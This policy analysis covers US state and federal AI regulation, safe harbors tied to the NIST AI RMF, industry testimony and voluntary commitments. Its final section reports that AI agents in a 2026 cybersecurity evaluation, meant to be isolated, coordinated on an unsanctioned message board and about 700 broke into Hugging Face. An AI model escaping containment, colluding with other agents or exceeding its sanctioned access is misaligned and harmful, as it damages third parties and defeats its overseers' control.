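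No company ever used the safe harbors in Colorado's 2024 AI law. Colorado moved the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026, and a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, so the 2024 law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST or the AI RMF and instead imposes specific duties. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Deployers must notify people that they use automated technology in important decisions. After an adverse decision, they must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable. Complying with the new law is not a defense under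 any other law.

| Law | What following the AI RMF gives | What else the company must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Protection from liability under the Act for a violation found by internal review | Discover the violation itself | In force |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Part of an affirmative defense, and a benchmark for the required risk program | For the defense: discover and cure the violation, meet ISO/IEC 42001 too, and prove it all | Replaced before taking effect |
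| Colorado SB 26-189 | No stated protection | Meet the law's own disclosure, review and record-keeping duties | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

A pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the new Colorado law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's legislature complicated the case for safe harbors when it replaced the duty of "reasonable care" with a list of required notices and records. A safe harbor helps a company most when the underlying duty is broad and vague, as "reasonable care" is. After the change, companies had less need of a framework to show that they had behaved reasonably.

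### A hiring-tool company meets the attorney general

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. At a customer's request, an engineer adds a setting that lowers the rank of anyone who finished school before 2000, to screen out older workers. An internal review finds the setting six months later, and the Texas attorney general learns of it.

Before suing, the attorney general must send written notice and wait 60 days. In that time the company can remove the setting, change its policies and send the state a statement with supporting documents. If that cures the violation, the attorney general can't sue, so the company doesn't need the AI RMF as a safe harbor.

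But some applicants have already missed out on jobs, and a court might decide that the company cannot cure that. The penalty for an uncurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000. The framework clause could protect the company from that penalty. The company would show that an internal review had found the setting, and would offer its policies, risk records and test results as evidence of substantial compliance with the AI RMF. The state could reply that a company with a working risk program would have stopped the engineer. Texas does not define substantial compliance, so the judge would have to decide how much one serious failure counts against an otherwise good program.

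Suppose instead that the software had no such setting but ranked older applicants lower because of patterns in its training data. Texas would probably lose its case even if the company had no safe harbor, because unequal results alone don't prove intent. Colorado's 2024 law was aimed at this kind of case. Under it, the company would have had to correct the software and prove that it complied with the required frameworks.

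Under Colorado's 2026 law, the attorney general would instead ask whether the company had told employers about the software's known limitations. Its AI RMF records might help it answer, but would not give it immunity. A rejected applicant could still sue under the state's discrimination law, and the court would divide fault between the software company and the employer. Federal discrimination law would apply in every version of the example.

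### The protection industry has requested

In its March 2025 comments, TechNet encouraged "evidence-based regulatory tools like safe harbors", which it said let industry test and share best practices. It also repeated its 2023 advice to model future AI regulations on the AI RMF, but it did not expressly ask for companies that follow the framework to be protected from liability, the more specific arrangement that Texas and Colorado had in mind. TechNet also suggested tax credits, grants and preference in government contracts, which would reward responsible practices without changing liability.

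In October 2026, the Chamber sought a different kind of protection in Colorado, one that would give companies time whatever framework they use. Crenshaw asked the state to delay obligations until at least twelve months after it publishes final rules or, failing that, to phase them in. If the state could not extend the deadline, the Chamber wanted the rules to include the state's promise of lenient enforcement and a clearer right to fix violations.

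The best argument for a safe harbor tied to the AI RMF is that it would encourage companies to test their software for bias. A company that tests and records a problem creates evidence that an opponent can use against it, a risk it can avoid by not testing. Legal protection for careful reviews would reduce that risk. The benefit depends on courts rewarding real reviews, which is difficult with a document like the AI RMF.

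### Three ways the protection can fail

The framework sets no threshold for compliance, yet the Texas safe harbor depends on whether a company "substantially complies" with the generative AI profile, and Colorado's would have depended on whether it was "in compliance" with the AI RMF. A lenient court could protect any company with written policies, while a strict one could leave even careful companies unsure whether they are protected. Colorado's 2024 law allowed the attorney general to write rules on what the defense required, which could have supplied a threshold. Independent audits could also help, but in October 2023 TechNet opposed requiring them because AI auditors had no established credentials. A more exact definition of compliance would let companies rely more on the safe harbor, but it would also bring the framework closer to the prescriptive rules that industry opposes.

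NIST can also change what state law protects. Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the generative AI profile, so a federal revision can alter the conditions for immunity without action by the state legislature. A company could drop a testing practice that NIST removed from the profile and keep its protection, but it could fall out of compliance as soon as NIST added one. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defense in data-breach suits if they follow a recognized cybersecurity framework, and allows them a year to catch up when the framework changes. Texas gives no such grace period, though a company could fall back on another recognized framework. NIST plans to revise the AI RMF and may rename it, so the lack of a grace period could matter in practice.

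Courts may also use the framework where no statute tells them to. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken. An injured person can offer a respected voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care, and a company's failure to follow it can count against the company. Following common practice does not always protect a company from liability either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt sensible precautions.

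Voluntary status therefore protects a company from a penalty for ignoring the AI RMF, but the company may still have to explain in court why it did. That explanation becomes harder as industry promotes the framework more successfully. A safe harbor would help only with the claims its text covers. The Texas defense applies to suits that the attorney general brings under the Act, and Colorado's would have had the same limit, so neither would stop a rejected applicant from suing under another law.

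## Binding duties that some in industry accept, and the record of voluntary practice

BSA, a trade group, wanted the AI RMF to stay voluntary but also wanted Congress to regulate AI. On September 12, 2023, its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, told a Senate subcommittee that best practices are "not enough, and legislation is needed". Senators Hickenlooper and Blackburn, who led the subcommittee, had asked the associations about the framework that spring.

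### What BSA asked Congress to require

*Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (2023) proposed a law requiring companies to set up risk management programs, carry out annual impact assessments for high-risk uses, and publicly certify that they had done both. Espinel wanted the law to focus on systems that determine a person's eligibility for housing, work, credit, education, health care, insurance or access to public places. It would not cover software that sorts files or suggests fonts. Developers and deployers would have different duties.

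In one of her examples, hospitals used an algorithm to identify patients who needed urgent care, and it relied on past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Outside researchers found the error, but an early assessment of whether spending was a fair measure of need could have caught it before any hospital used the system.

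Espinel noted that privacy laws in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia already required impact assessments for some uses of data. In 2021, BSA had also published its own guide to assessing AI for bias. The duties would have been familiar to many of its members, and probably cheaper than for a company starting from nothing. BSA also had a commercial reason to want them. Its members sell AI to other businesses, and Espinel argued that customers will only adopt AI they trust.

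### A duty with a free choice of method

In the same testimony, Espinel called the AI RMF a voluntary tool and "one way" for a company to build the program she wanted Congress to require. Her proposal would not have required companies to follow the framework itself.

Under BSA's proposal, an employer that ranks job applicants with software would need a risk management program, but it could build one from the AI RMF, BSA's guide or an international standard. A regulator would check whether the program existed, whether the employer had assessed the software that year and whether it had certified both. Under a mandate to follow the AI RMF, the regulator would have to judge whether the employer had achieved the framework's outcomes, most of which have no pass mark.

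BSA's version is easier to enforce, but a company could satisfy it with poor work. The employer might find that older applicants rank lower, make a small change, decide the remaining gap is acceptable and truthfully certify that it did the assessment. Espinel said companies should have to act on the risks they find, but she did not say how much they must reduce them, which agency would enforce the law or what the penalty would be. Public certification would still go further than the AI RMF, because a company that certified falsely could face a claim of deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act.

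### What BSA asks for now

BSA still supports binding duties, though its requests to Congress have changed. Its *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement* (May 2024) praised the state's first AI law for requiring impact assessments and risk management programs. Two years later BSA opposed the replacement bill, mainly because it could make developers liable under the state's discrimination law for their customers' decisions. BSA's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026) recommends giving each company clear obligations that fit its role and holding it liable if it fails to meet them. A companion BSA statement, *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns*, still supports laws that require developers and deployers to "undertake robust assessments".

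In Washington, the emphasis has moved to the most capable models. BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (January 2026) suggests that Congress could require developers of these models to write a safety framework and disclose information about it. Such a law would displace state laws on the same issue and leave other state laws in place.

By July, BSA (2026) was asking the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee for a broader national standard covering the development and use of AI. In its letter, BSA supports a binding duty to put machine-readable labels in AI-generated images, audio and video. It also accepts that safety rules for frontier models "may be appropriate" if they target serious national security risks, such as expert-level help with biological weapons. The letter does not mention the AI RMF or repeat the 2023 call for risk management programs, annual assessments and certification.

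BSA left assessments out of the July letter without retracting its support for them, and it had defended them in Colorado two months earlier. But a senator who relied on the letter would not learn that BSA had once asked for them in federal law. The letter also opposes routine reports to regulators, who could instead request documents when they suspect a violation. Regulators would then need some other reason for suspicion before they could look at a company's work.

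### Where the other associations differ

ITI testified at the same hearing as Espinel and was much more cautious. Strayer (2023), in *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*, argued that Congress should pass new AI legislation only where existing law is missing or inadequate for a specific harm. He wanted policymakers to first evaluate how companies were adopting the AI RMF.

The two groups differed most clearly on impact assessments. Espinel wanted Congress to require them for high-risk uses. Strayer said ITI had objected to a 2022 privacy bill because it "prematurely" included assessments and could have covered nearly every algorithm. BSA's proposal was narrower than that bill, so the disagreement may be partly about scope, but ITI did not offer a narrower duty. ITI did suggest that the government explore adding the AI RMF to federal contracts. A supplier that signed such a contract would have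 to use the framework, but it could avoid the obligation by not selling to the government.

A year earlier, the Chamber had argued for voluntary tools before a House Science subcommittee. Crenshaw (2022), in *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw*, said that new regulation "is not always the answer" for emerging technologies. His main example, apart from the AI RMF, was a program in which more than two dozen developers of self-driving vehicles had sent voluntary safety assessments to the federal road safety agency. This participation shows that companies will join such a program, but not that their vehicles became safer. The agency had also ordered companies in June 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving, with penalties for failing to do so.

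The U.S. Chamber of Commerce left more room for regulation in June 2023. In its letter to the two senators, it recommended the AI RMF to companies large and small, "in particular for low-risk uses of AI". It also quoted a commission it had set up, which thought the AI RMF and similar guidance "should supplement rules and standards" for lower-risk uses. Both passages imply that guidance may not be enough for high-risk uses, but the Chamber didn't say in the letter what should apply to them.

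TechNet made its clearest recent statement in response to the White House's March 2026 legislative proposals. It called for a federal law focused on high-risk uses and national security, with NIST developing the standards, but did not say whether companies would have to follow those standards.

### What the developers told Congress

The developers have mostly asked Congress for measures other than mandatory use of the AI RMF. Their main testimony dates from 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a political issue.

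| Company | Witness | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, May | A federal agency to license models above a certain level of capability |
| IBM | Christina Montgomery, May | Rules for particular uses, strictest where the risk is highest, with impact assessments |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, July | Testing and auditing of new, more powerful models, and more money for NIST's work on measurement |
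| Microsoft | Brad Smith, September | Licensing for the most capable models, and safety brakes on AI that runs critical infrastructure |
| Meta | Yann LeCun, September | Mainly a defense of openly released models |

IBM, a BSA member, took the position closest to Espinel's. Altman, Amodei and Smith were mainly concerned with a small number of very capable models. A licensing law for those models would not affect an employer that buys ranking software, but the AI RMF is meant for that employer as much as for OpenAI. A developer can therefore support licensing and a voluntary AI RMF without contradicting itself. An established developer may also gain from licensing, since it can afford the process more easily than a new competitor.

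Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and the heads of Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM attended a closed Senate forum in September 2023. Senator Chuck Schumer said afterward that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. The show of hands is weak evidence of support for any particular law, because "a role" could mean anything from funding research to licensing.

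Some of this support did not last. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release models. Anthropic moved toward a narrower request, for a federal transparency standard.

OpenAI's leaders returned to the idea of limits in November 2026, when Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that OpenAI and other laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. They suggested measuring a model's ability by how well it predicts text. Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that developers could easily game this measure.

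Laboratories would share a limit, whereas the AI RMF lets each decide how much risk to accept. But an agreement among companies binds only those that join it, unless a government enforces it.

### The White House's testing framework

Several of the same developers take part in a White House framework that is easy to confuse with NIST's. It began with an executive order of June 2, 2026, which asked developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The order "stopped well short of a mandatory regime" (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*).

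US officials finished a voluntary AI framework in early August. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that it covers tests of models' hacking abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed it at the White House on August 4, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The administration had not published it as of September 10, CBS News reported.

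The AI RMF, by contrast, is public and involves no government test. Outsiders can compare a company's practices with it, which they cannot do with a framework the government has not released.

ITI supported the approach. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the executive order was a constructive step. He asked Congress to make CAISI permanent in law and increase its funding. This would require the government to keep the center without requiring any developer to submit a model.

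In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further commitment that included internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

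### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Pascal's objection also applies to the AI RMF. A careless company can ignore a voluntary framework, or announce that it follows the framework and change very little. The companies most likely to use it well may be those that would have managed their risks anyway.

The best test of this concern comes from the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own wording. They searched for public evidence from each company through the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence.

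The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to copy a model. The average score in that area was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is not always what they did. Only one of the eight commitments included public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some of the companies that scored zero on model weights largely do not develop models, so the commitment barely applied to them. The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, since a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway.

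Even with these limits, the results are evidence against relying on promises alone. The companies made their commitments publicly to the White House, yet for nearly half of the indicators an outsider could not confirm that they had kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, fit each company's role and allow the public to verify them. Use of the AI RMF is harder to verify than the White House commitments were, because a company can use the framework without telling anyone what it has done.

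There is less evidence about the AI RMF itself. In 2023 ITI said its members were "actively adopting" it but did not say how many. Even with a count, readers would know little about how much of the framework each member used.

A binding duty does not guarantee compliance either. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain hiring software to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Some of the others may not have used such software, and the law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their software is covered. Congress could create the same problem by adopting BSA's three duties but letting each company decide which of its uses are high-risk.

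### The reply that existing law already applies

Industry responds that a voluntary AI RMF does not leave companies free to do harm. Crenshaw told the House subcommittee that AI "does not exist in a legal vacuum" and that fear of liability already makes companies careful. Strayer listed laws that could apply, including the Civil Rights Act for discrimination, the Federal Trade Commission Act for deception, product liability law for physical injury and health privacy law for medical data.

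The reply is right that the laws apply, but many take effect only after someone has been harmed and can show it. An applicant may never learn that software ranked them low. In the hospital example, discrimination law could apply to the result, but it did not require the hospitals to check what the algorithm was predicting. Espinel's proposed duties would require companies to look for problems before anyone sues.

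The law is also less clear than Strayer's list suggests. Duball reported that Anthropic, in its prospectus for investors, warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. Such uncertainty can make a company cautious, but the company still has little idea what precautions to take.

Neither association opposed all new law. Both Crenshaw and Strayer asked Congress for a national privacy statute that would displace state laws.

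### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI had the best score in the study by Wang and colleagues. The study ended 19 months before the attack, so it doesn't describe the company's practices in July 2026. Still, a company can document commitments without having effective controls. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that the company had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. The AI RMF asks organizations to encourage a safety-first attitude and to have a working way to shut systems down, but NIST could not have compelled OpenAI to do either.

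The break-in is better evidence for separate rules on how developers test their most capable models than for making the AI RMF mandatory. It does not show that the framework failed, which would require evidence that OpenAI had applied it to this evaluation. It also does not show that a mandate would have worked. The assessments BSA proposed in 2023 might not have covered the evaluation, because the agents were not deciding anyone's eligibility for a job or a loan.

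The break-in has also given the courts a chance to test industry's reply about existing law. Plaintiffs in a private class action accuse OpenAI of violating a California law on computer access and fraud. They also cite the state's 2025 law on frontier models to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense, according to Duball. California filed its own suit on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2026). If the state wins, industry will have a strong example of a court holding a developer responsible without any duty to follow the AI RMF, though the judgment would come long after the break-in.
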